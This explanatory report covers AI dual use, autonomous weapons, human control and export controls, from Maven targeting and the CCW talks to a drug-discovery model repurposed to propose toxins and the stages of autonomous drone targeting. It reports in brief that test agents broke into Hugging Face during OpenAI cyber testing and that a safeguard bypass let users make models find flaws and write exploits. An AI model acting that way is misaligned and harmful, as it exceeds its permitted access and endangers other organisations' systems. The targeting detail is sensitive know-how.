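# AI as Tool and Weapon: Dual Use, Autonomous Weapons and Human Control

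## How can AI be both a tool and a weapon?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computing techniques that let machines do things that once took a human mind, such as recognising objects in pictures, handling ordinary language or navigating unfamiliar ground. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term in roughly this sense. Armed forces use these techniques to write memos, plan maintenance, search drone video and suggest targets. Some weapons use them to find and strike a target after launch. Civilians use many of the same techniques, and sometimes the same model (a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot). This overlap makes it hard to say exactly what a law, a treaty or a company's terms of use should permit or forbid.

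### Two meanings of dual-use

Technology that can be both a tool and a weapon is usually called "dual-use", a term with two meanings. In export control, it means usable for both civilian and military purposes. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, gives this definition in its summary of the EU's export rules and explicitly includes software. The term can also describe a technology that has a benign main purpose but also a harmful use that its developers did not intend. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) sets out both meanings and traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes.

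The two meanings of dual use overlap, but a military use can be harmless and a harmful use can be civilian. An army that uses a chatbot to sort leave requests puts a civilian product to military use without harming anyone, while a thief who uses the same chatbot to write malicious code does harm without any military involvement. Righetti and Boulanin say that military use does not have to be misuse, and their examples show why the difference matters. Betaflight is a free flight-control program for small drones, and Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that crash into their targets and explode. The Islamic State has flown commercial drones with open-source software for almost a decade. Both cases are plainly dual use in the civilian-or-military sense. Whether the Ukrainian drones also count as a *harmful* use depends on what one thinks of the war, so examining the code can't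 settle it.

Dual use also extends beyond devices and programs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in disaster response, describes it as a movement of capabilities between settings, including datasets, expertise, procurement models and even categories. A system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance. A label that rescuers created to find people in need may later mark them as a security threat. The paper raises these as possibilities rather than documented cases, but they explain why checking only finished products could miss much of what moves between settings.

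### Four relations between AI and force

How far a piece of software stands from an act of violence varies enormously, and four examples cover most of the range.

Office work is the military use of AI most distant from physical harm. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure website where its staff can use a special version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and at the end of August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. By then the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*. Lopez lists the uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration in the Pentagon's own news item, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Mistakes in this routine work can still matter. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out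 in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, that a language model might replace a legal term in a policy document with a near-synonym that means something different in law, and that someone relying on the document might then act illegally. But the error would have to pass through many people and a lot of paperwork before it hurt anyone.

A decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject, is much closer to a weapon. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. Image-recognition models scan live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. When a user selects a box,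 the software proposes and ranks the forces that could strike the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. US policy still requires a person to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), but how much judgement a person can exercise at that pace is contested.

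With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular target. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, is a simple example. People decide whether, when and where to launch it, but the weapon then picks out a radar signal and flies into the source. Wood and colleagues list it, along with the older American Shrike missile, among weapons that make the final selection within limits people set in advance.

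In the remaining relation, no army is involved, and someone uses a model that a company built for ordinary customers to prepare or carry out an attack. Criminals already do this in cyberspace, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the announcement of that report, says that AI systems can write harmful code and find weaknesses in software, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to attack on their own. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, adds from the same report that attackers with links to states also use AI, and that at the time of the report it helped attackers most with preparation. The blog also notes that a model that can find a software weakness for an attacker can find it for a defender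 too, so restricting the first use may slow down the second.

### What turns a tool into part of a weapon

Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a commercial product, has had both civilian and military uses. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, writes that the same model people can use for a marketing email or a dinner recipe also played a part in the attack on Iran. She relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.

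Claude's role is less clear than that list suggests. Defense One describes it as an add-on to Maven that does not recommend targets directly, but helps the other modules work together and makes them easier for the operator to query. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model (the kind of AI that produces text). CSIS reports a bigger role for language models. A former technology chief for Maven says they can take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An anonymous official credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. These accounts may all be true, since a model can speed up targeting without naming a target. But "target identification" is hard to reconcile with Defense One's version,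 which relies on one journalist's description, and no public information resolves the conflict.

In any of these versions, though, the recipe-writing model needed classified networks, intelligence feeds, a screen for ordering strikes and an air force before it could play a part in a bombing. In other surroundings, the same software can be used for paperwork. The same is true of Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), officials say the platform also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and the Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand.

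Wood and colleagues conclude from cases like these that people should stop arguing about "military AI" in general. They borrow the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than the railway. They think people can rarely tell from a system alone whether a given use of it is permissible, and that the context and the limits people put on it usually matter far more.

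Some AI systems are only weapons. The Harpy, for example, carries a warhead and has no civilian version. Even among civilian tools, some need much less work than others to become dangerous. Righetti and Boulanin consider flight-control software for drones riskier than an open-source surgical robot, because people are more likely to misuse it directly and because drones can do harm on a larger scale. They also consider a tested software package riskier than a theoretical paper, which leaves an attacker with most of the engineering still to do. The design of software determines how much has to be added before it can hurt anyone, but seldom who will add it or why.

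### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Bruun and colleagues give the common characterisation in much the same words, though governments still argue over the details. After a person switches the weapon on, it selects targets by using its sensors to look for a match with a target profile, the sensor pattern or description it treats as a target, and a match triggers the attack.

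The user may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, makes the stronger claim that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The paper advocates a new treaty, and how much users know surely varies. Someone who fires an anti-radar missile at a known air-defence site knows much more than someone who sends a weapon to search a wide area for hours.

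People often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it:

- A person **in the loop** must approve each attack. The pilot of a remotely operated drone who decides when to fire is in the loop.
- A person **on the loop** can watch the weapon and stop it, but the weapon does not wait for approval. Think of a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor can order it to cease.
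- A person **out of the loop** has no part in the attack after activation, as with a Harpy in flight.

The labels describe a person's place in the procedure, not how well that person understands what is going on. An officer who approves targets every few seconds is in the loop, yet may give less thought to each strike than a planner who spent a week deciding where to send a weapon that nobody can call back.

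A single weapon can also become autonomous partway through its flight. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a "Last Mile module" that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. If the operator had already marked a particular vehicle, a human still chose the target, and the module only steers the drone to it. If the module picks the vehicle, the drone is an autonomous weapon for the last stretch of its flight. Wood and colleagues say that such drones will often not be autonomous weapons in the proper sense, but will still have the capability to act as them.

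In its guide to the subject, the Turkish news outlet Anews corrects the common assumptions that all military drones are autonomous and that all autonomous weapons use AI. A human operator may make all of a drone's decisions about targets and force. An autonomous weapon can work with just a sensor that responds to radar signals and a fixed rule about what to do next, which is why such weapons have existed for decades. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise, but it may also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

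### The laws of war and the Geneva convention

Existing law already covers all of these weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules that governs conduct in war, contains three that come up constantly in this debate:

- **Distinction:** parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
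- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which include checking that a target is a lawful one and choosing means and methods that reduce the harm.

States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, as Bruun and colleagues report. They disagree about whether it is sufficient.

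Most of that argument takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are set out in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support.

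The debate itself is not very old:

- **2012–2014.** Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, in the same month that the US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. In May 2014 the CCW's parties held their first informal meeting of experts on the subject.
- **2016–2025.** In December 2016 the parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, the name that the Geneva talks use. It has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether the result would be legally binding.
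- **2026.** Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in public over the company's refusal to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the GGE two more years and left open whether any new rules will bind anyone.

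## Why are the usual controls on dual-use goods hard to apply to AI?

Governments have long tried to keep dangerous goods from the wrong buyers without stopping ordinary trade in them. They mainly use export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. Treaties go further for chemical and biological weapons and ban them. Both approaches are designed for physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and store, whereas a trained AI model is a file.

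### Lists, licences and inspectors

Export control starts with a list of sensitive items, each described in technical terms. A company that wants to sell one abroad must apply for a licence and declare who will receive it and what for. Many governments also have "catch-all" rules that let officials require a licence for an unlisted item if it is headed for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

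The best-known list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and India but not China. According to the WTO, the group decides by consensus and its decisions are politically but not legally binding, so each government has to write the list into its own law. Updates to the list mostly cover hardware. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but no AI models. Russia has slowed the process further by vetoing several additions, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls on some of the disputed items anyway.

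The Chemical Weapons Convention instead bans chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, in amounts consistent with that use. The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, but these guide verification by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to chemical plants. This has worked well for old stockpiles. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 members had destroyed more than 99% of their declared stockpiles under OPCW supervision. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar ban but no inspection system.

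### Where AI models slip through

Export controls on dual-use goods rely on lists, and much of AI is hard to match to a listed item. According to Kolja Brockmann's background paper for SIPRI, controls can cover software that is itself listed or was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They can also cover technology, which includes technical data and might include a trained model, if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide one particular missile would probably meet these tests. A general learning algorithm usually would not, even if the finished model built on it would. Off-the-shelf models are even harder to control, because a military system may use one that was not designed for it. Brockmann concedes that controls could not cover all such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

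A large exemption also covers anything in the public domain. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that the Wassenaar states consider whether they can effectively control an item's export before they list it. Free software is hard to control because anyone can download it, so requiring a licence would mostly burden the people who apply for one.

The United States tried to add AI models to its control list in January 2025, when it introduced a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that together hold its abilities. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and the officials who wrote it believed that no existing model qualified. It exempted all published weights. It also exempted any unpublished model trained with less computing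 power than the most powerful published one, so each bigger open release would have raised the threshold. A forum post, *The open weight paradox*, calls the result largely symbolic. That seems a fair description of its effect, though it made sense to exempt what anyone can already download. The government never enforced the control and formally deleted it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

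The 2025 rule also shows why adaptation is a problem. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on specialised examples, and it costs far less than building the model. Under the rule, a company could take a published model, add up to 10% more training (or 10²⁵ operations, if that was higher), keep the result secret and still need no licence for it. Often fine-tuning isn't even necessary, because a user can move a general model from one job to another by typing different instructions. This makes a declared end use much less informative than it is for a machine tool. Fine-tuning does help officials in one respect, because many arms makers collect and label their own training data. Brockmann points out that this makes it easier to show that they designed a model for a military purpose.

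Export licences are harder to enforce for AI models because a company can send a copy abroad over the internet at almost no cost, without it passing through customs. Authorities therefore depend on audits and digital forensics to detect violations. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

AI is also hard to control because private companies lead its development and compete fiercely over it, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) borrow this comparison from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI also changes so quickly that the technology under negotiation may be out of date before the talks end.

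Inspection may be the hardest step. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty.

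### A drug-discovery program turned around

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control meeting invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how others might misuse its technology. The company's software was normally set to avoid toxic molecules. To prepare for the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues set it to look for them instead. They published the results in 2022, and the experiment is now the standard example of misuse in this field. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, a few salt-sized grains of which can kill, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers said that the possibility of misuse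 had never occurred to them before.

The results were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the experiment still showed how easily someone could redirect the software, whether or not any particular molecule would have been as poisonous as predicted. Brackmann and colleagues, including Cédric Invernizzi, who had also worked on the experiment, offer some reassurance, arguing that someone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to make a known agent than to work out how to produce a new one.

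Export controls would not have stopped this, because the company owned its software legally, sent nothing abroad and had no controlled chemical on the premises. A list of known poisons would not have covered the new molecules. The convention's ban would have, because any of them would be a chemical weapon if someone made it for that purpose. A ban based on purpose can therefore keep up with AI better than a list can, although inspectors still need some idea of what to look for. The OPCW's scientific advisers have since addressed the subject in their report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

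### Can a chatbot get a novice through the laboratory?

Turning a list of molecules or a chatbot's advice about biology into a weapon takes much more work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with some of the laboratory work involved. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had the use of a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could search the internet but not use AI, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its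 genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus common in research, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

Only 4 of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was statistically significant. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

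The team then pooled all the tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough that biosecurity officials would worry about it.

So the trial is decent evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could walk a beginner through this kind of work. As evidence that the models made no difference, it is much weaker. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with so few finishers they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In some ways a real attempt would be harder than the trial, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the staff had simplified some of the tasks. But the models are now more than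 a year old, and a trial of beginners can't show what AI does for trained biologists. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their figures as a worst case. (One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The team registered its main outcome in advance, which limits how far a funder's interests could have shaped the result.)

### Cyber capability needs no laboratory

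A capable model faces far fewer obstacles to causing harm in computer security. Attack code is text, which is what language models produce, and a model with access to a computer can run the code itself. The laboratory trial therefore offers little reassurance about cyberattacks.

In June 2026 the US government faced this problem with two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share the same underlying technology, but Fable has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A control list that described only the underlying model would cover both products, even though Fable is meant to be safe for the general public. If the list also described the safeguards, a product's legal status would depend on how well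 its filters worked.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had told officials about a way round the safeguards. The method reportedly let users make the model find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports.

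According to Mayer Brown's analysis, the order stretched the law in several ways. Officials had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They did not identify the listed item for which these models were supposedly "required". They also treated access through an API (a connection that lets a customer use a model on the company's own computers) as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not one. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its powers. The department did have a factual basis for acting, since public reports suggested that hostile intelligence services could find the models useful. But the legal tool it used did not allow narrow restrictions, and for a while the models were unavailable to defenders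 as well as attackers.

The Hugging Face intrusion a month later involved no export. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a licence officer would have had no foreign buyer or end-use declaration to examine. Preventing a repeat depends on how securely a company runs its tests, which export law was never meant to govern.

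### Which levers still work?

Computer chips are the part of AI most like a traditional controlled good, because they are physical objects that officials can count and training the most capable models takes large numbers of them. Until recently, a foreign company could get around restrictions on buying chips by renting computing power in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that this service was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

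A US rule of November 2026 closes much of that gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying the chips must seek permission, and suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers.

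Restricting access to chips is probably the most effective way to control who can train the next generation of large models. It is much less effective against models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. It also affects civilian as well as military uses, since the same chips can serve a hospital's research or a missile programme.

Tiered access means giving the public a restricted version of a model and approved users a fuller one. Mythos 5 went first to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States, and OpenAI reserves the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra for a small group. Urbina and his colleagues had recommended a similar approach for drug-discovery models, with use through an API and the code available only on request. Tiered access works like export licensing, with a declared end user, except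 that a company grants the licence. A company can do this faster than a government and can watch what customers do after approval, which an export officer rarely can, but it also has a commercial interest in approving them.

The public tier is only as safe as its safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. The June order came after a single way around these safeguards was discovered, and Anthropic restored the models with new classifiers aimed at such bypasses. Safeguards like these need constant repair, and the developer can make these repairs only while it keeps the model on its own computers.

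Publishing the weights ends that possibility. Users can then run the model where its developer can't see them and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Publication also lets outsiders study and adapt a model without the company's permission, and the US government has wanted American open models to spread. In August 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The government's strictest control, the June order, therefore applied to models that their developer could still switch off. Published weights remain largely outside the system, even though nobody can switch them off. The decision to publish may therefore matter more than any later licence.

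Rules on use avoid many of these problems because they apply regardless of what the software is or how its user got it. The bans on chemical and biological weapons and the laws of war already work this way. There are far fewer rules to enforce on other military uses of AI. Brockmann finds no agreed norms on which of them are dangerous enough to justify especially strict export controls. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI in Europe, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that sells a hiring tool in Europe may therefore have more duties under the act than one that sells targeting software to an army. Some AI companies ban weapons use in their terms, but those terms bind only their customers.

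### Is "AI" too broad a category to control?

Wood and colleagues, who object to arguments about "military AI" in general, would say that much of this effort is misdirected. They want lawmakers to regulate particular systems and applications instead of "AI" as such, because a rule written for both a drone swarm and a program that drafts memos will fit neither well.

This is hard to dispute as a criticism of loose drafting, and the workable proposals already follow the advice. Brockmann suggests new list entries for specific technologies, such as facial recognition, and clearer official positions on end uses, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds that concern it instead of writing to one company at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. Chemistry is at least as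 broad a category as AI, but the convention did not have to control all of it because it could specify which uses to forbid.

The advice to name a particular system is less helpful for general-purpose models. It works for a missile's guidance software, which does one job. But an official who knows that someone is using Mythos 5 can't tell from that whether the person is repairing a hospital's network or breaking into it. Rules for such models have to specify a capability or a use, and enforcing them requires knowing something about what users do. At present, the companies that run the models know far more about that than any export authority does.

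## How does a weapon find and attack a target by itself?

After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it has to sense its surroundings, detect something of interest, classify it against a target profile, track it, select it from any other candidates and attack. It may also have a way to call off the attack. A landmine goes from sensing to attacking in one movement, while a drone with a camera works in separate stages, and different things can go wrong at each.

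### Mines and radar-homing missiles

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to cover even landmines, as Lundgren and Wood note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A pressure mine has one sensor and fires its charge when there is enough weight on the plate. This rule is predictable but nearly useless for telling a soldier from a farmer, because they weigh about the same.

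The radar-homing Harpy has a much narrower target profile. Few civilian objects give off a signal like an air-defence radar's, so a match is decent evidence of a military target. However, the weapon cannot detect people near the radar, and it may lose its target if the crew turns the radar off.

People wrote the rules for both weapons and can read them. A learned image classifier instead develops its rule during training, when engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels. It can then recognise a truck from angles that nobody described in advance. But it may rely on something that happened to appear alongside trucks in the pictures, and its developers may not notice.

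### The chain on a drone with a camera

Suppose someone sends a small drone to look for military trucks. Its camera produces a stream of images, and every later step depends on their quality. Fog, rain, snow and darkness all make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which relies on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers up to early 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes.

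The detector draws boxes around things in each image that might be targets and gives each box a confidence score. Its developer has to choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. Distant objects are hard to detect at any threshold because they fill only a few pixels.

Classification gives each box a label, such as "truck" or "person". Many current programs detect and classify in a single pass. The labels in the ZIR kit, a Ukrainian module, include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, artillery and tanks. These are types of object, and they don't show which side a person or vehicle is on. Kate Bondar of CSIS told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

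Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next and continuously estimates the truck's position and direction. A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels and can lose the truck when it drives into shadow. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses neural networks to keep recognising a vehicle as its appearance changes. The commander of one Ukrainian drone unit found in testing that an AI system could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, according to Euromaidan Press, summarising *Forbes*.

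If several trucks qualify, the weapon needs a rule for choosing one, such as picking the nearest, the one with the highest score or the most valuable type. A bad rule can waste the drone on a truck that has already been destroyed. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot said that the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, can identify targets itself but can't tell whether they have already been destroyed. When CSIS did its interviews, more elaborate ranking, for instance by threat or distance from friendly troops, was technically possible, but Ukrainian forces were mostly using basic recognition and tracking.

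During the attack, the guidance software converts the track into steering commands. CSIS says the ZIR kit has a precision of roughly 90 cm and can engage targets moving at up to 64 km/h. Other systems will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

An operator who notices a school bus beside the truck needs a working radio link to call off the attack. If the enemy has jammed the link, the drone can stop only under rules already programmed into it, such as breaking off when it loses track of the target or leaves a permitted area. Those rules cover only situations that the designers thought of and the sensors can recognise.

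### Terminal guidance

In the most common arrangement in Ukraine, a person still picks the target and software flies the drone the last stretch. CSIS describes this process for VGI-9, a widely used system. The pilot flies the drone to the area while watching its video feed, finds a target and activates the lock. The onboard system then steers the drone into the selected point. While the link to the drone lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

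Terminal guidance is mainly a response to jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200–300 m, so a pilot steering by radio loses control of the drone just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lock on to the target from outside that radius and let the drone fly the rest of the way itself. This also helps against moving targets, because the radio signal can arrive two or three seconds late.

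CSIS's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, reports a similar preliminary increase, from 20% to 80%, in one brigade that uses his products. These are estimates from soldiers and people who sell the technology, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. The drone commander who tested the lock-on system says that a skilled pilot with good equipment can reach 80% without it. But other operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%, so the benefit seems to depend a lot on the unit and the amount of jamming.

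The pilot can also choose a target only loosely. One pilot told Pavlov and Hunder (Reuters, November 2025) that his guidance system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he sets a point 2–3 km away from a car during the approach, the system adjusts to the car. If his description is right, the software partly determines what the drone hits.

### From a marked target to a search area

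In terminal guidance, a pilot flips a switch to make the drone lock on to a target. A developer could replace the switch with a rule to lock on to anything inside given coordinates that the classifier labels "truck" with a score above 0.9. The drone would also need a search route and a way to choose between several trucks. Its camera, computer and explosive could stay the same, so an inspector who took it apart might find no difference.

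The ZIR kit comes close to this. CSIS reports that with ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, users can upload a mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone, without communication during the flight. The Fourth Law wants pilots to eventually need only to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy in 2025 that software, unlike hardware, "can be updated across the battlefield overnight".

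Making such a system reliable is much harder than uploading it. Terminal guidance relies on a person to judge what the target is, but in a search the classifier has to do this. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still depended on operators to identify targets and on retraining for new environments. A small drone also can't carry much computing power, and it can't use a distant data centre when jamming has cut its link. Azhnyuk himself said in 2025 that full autonomy was feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was nowhere in sight. This may be changing. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an American-made drone whose optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

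Drones in a swarm also share what they have detected and divide up the work, so that two of them don't dive at the same truck and another can take over if one crashes. Without this coordination, a group of drones flying at once is not a swarm. An enemy can jam the links the drones use to coordinate, and one false detection could send several of them to the wrong place. A swarm could still wait for a person to approve every target. CSIS found only small experiments by early 2025, and no swarm that could communicate, make decisions and adapt as a group.

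### Why a 95% accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

A drone that searches an area will pass many things that are not targets, so most of what its classifier flags can be wrong even if the classifier is usually right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone films 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both groups. It flags 95 of the 100 targets, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, which is 495. Of the 590 people it flags, only 95, or about 16%, are lawful targets.

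In general, if *p* is the share of targets among everyone seen, *s* the chance of flagging a target and *f* the chance of flagging anyone else, the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Now suppose civilians have left the area and the drone is looking for tanks. Of 200 vehicles in view, 180 are enemy tanks and 20 are something else. With the same error rates, the classifier flags 171 tanks and one other vehicle, so more than 99% of its flags are correct.

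| Invented example | People in an inhabited area | Vehicles in an emptied area |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seen | 10,000 | 200 |
| Lawful targets among them | 100 | 180 |
| Targets flagged | 95 | 171 |
| Others flagged | 495 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 99.4% |

The software is identical in both columns. Even if it were right 99% of the time, only half of its flags in the inhabited area would be correct. To get 95% of its flags right while still finding 95 of the 100 targets, it could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 of the other people. Where a commander sends the weapon can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the software's accuracy.

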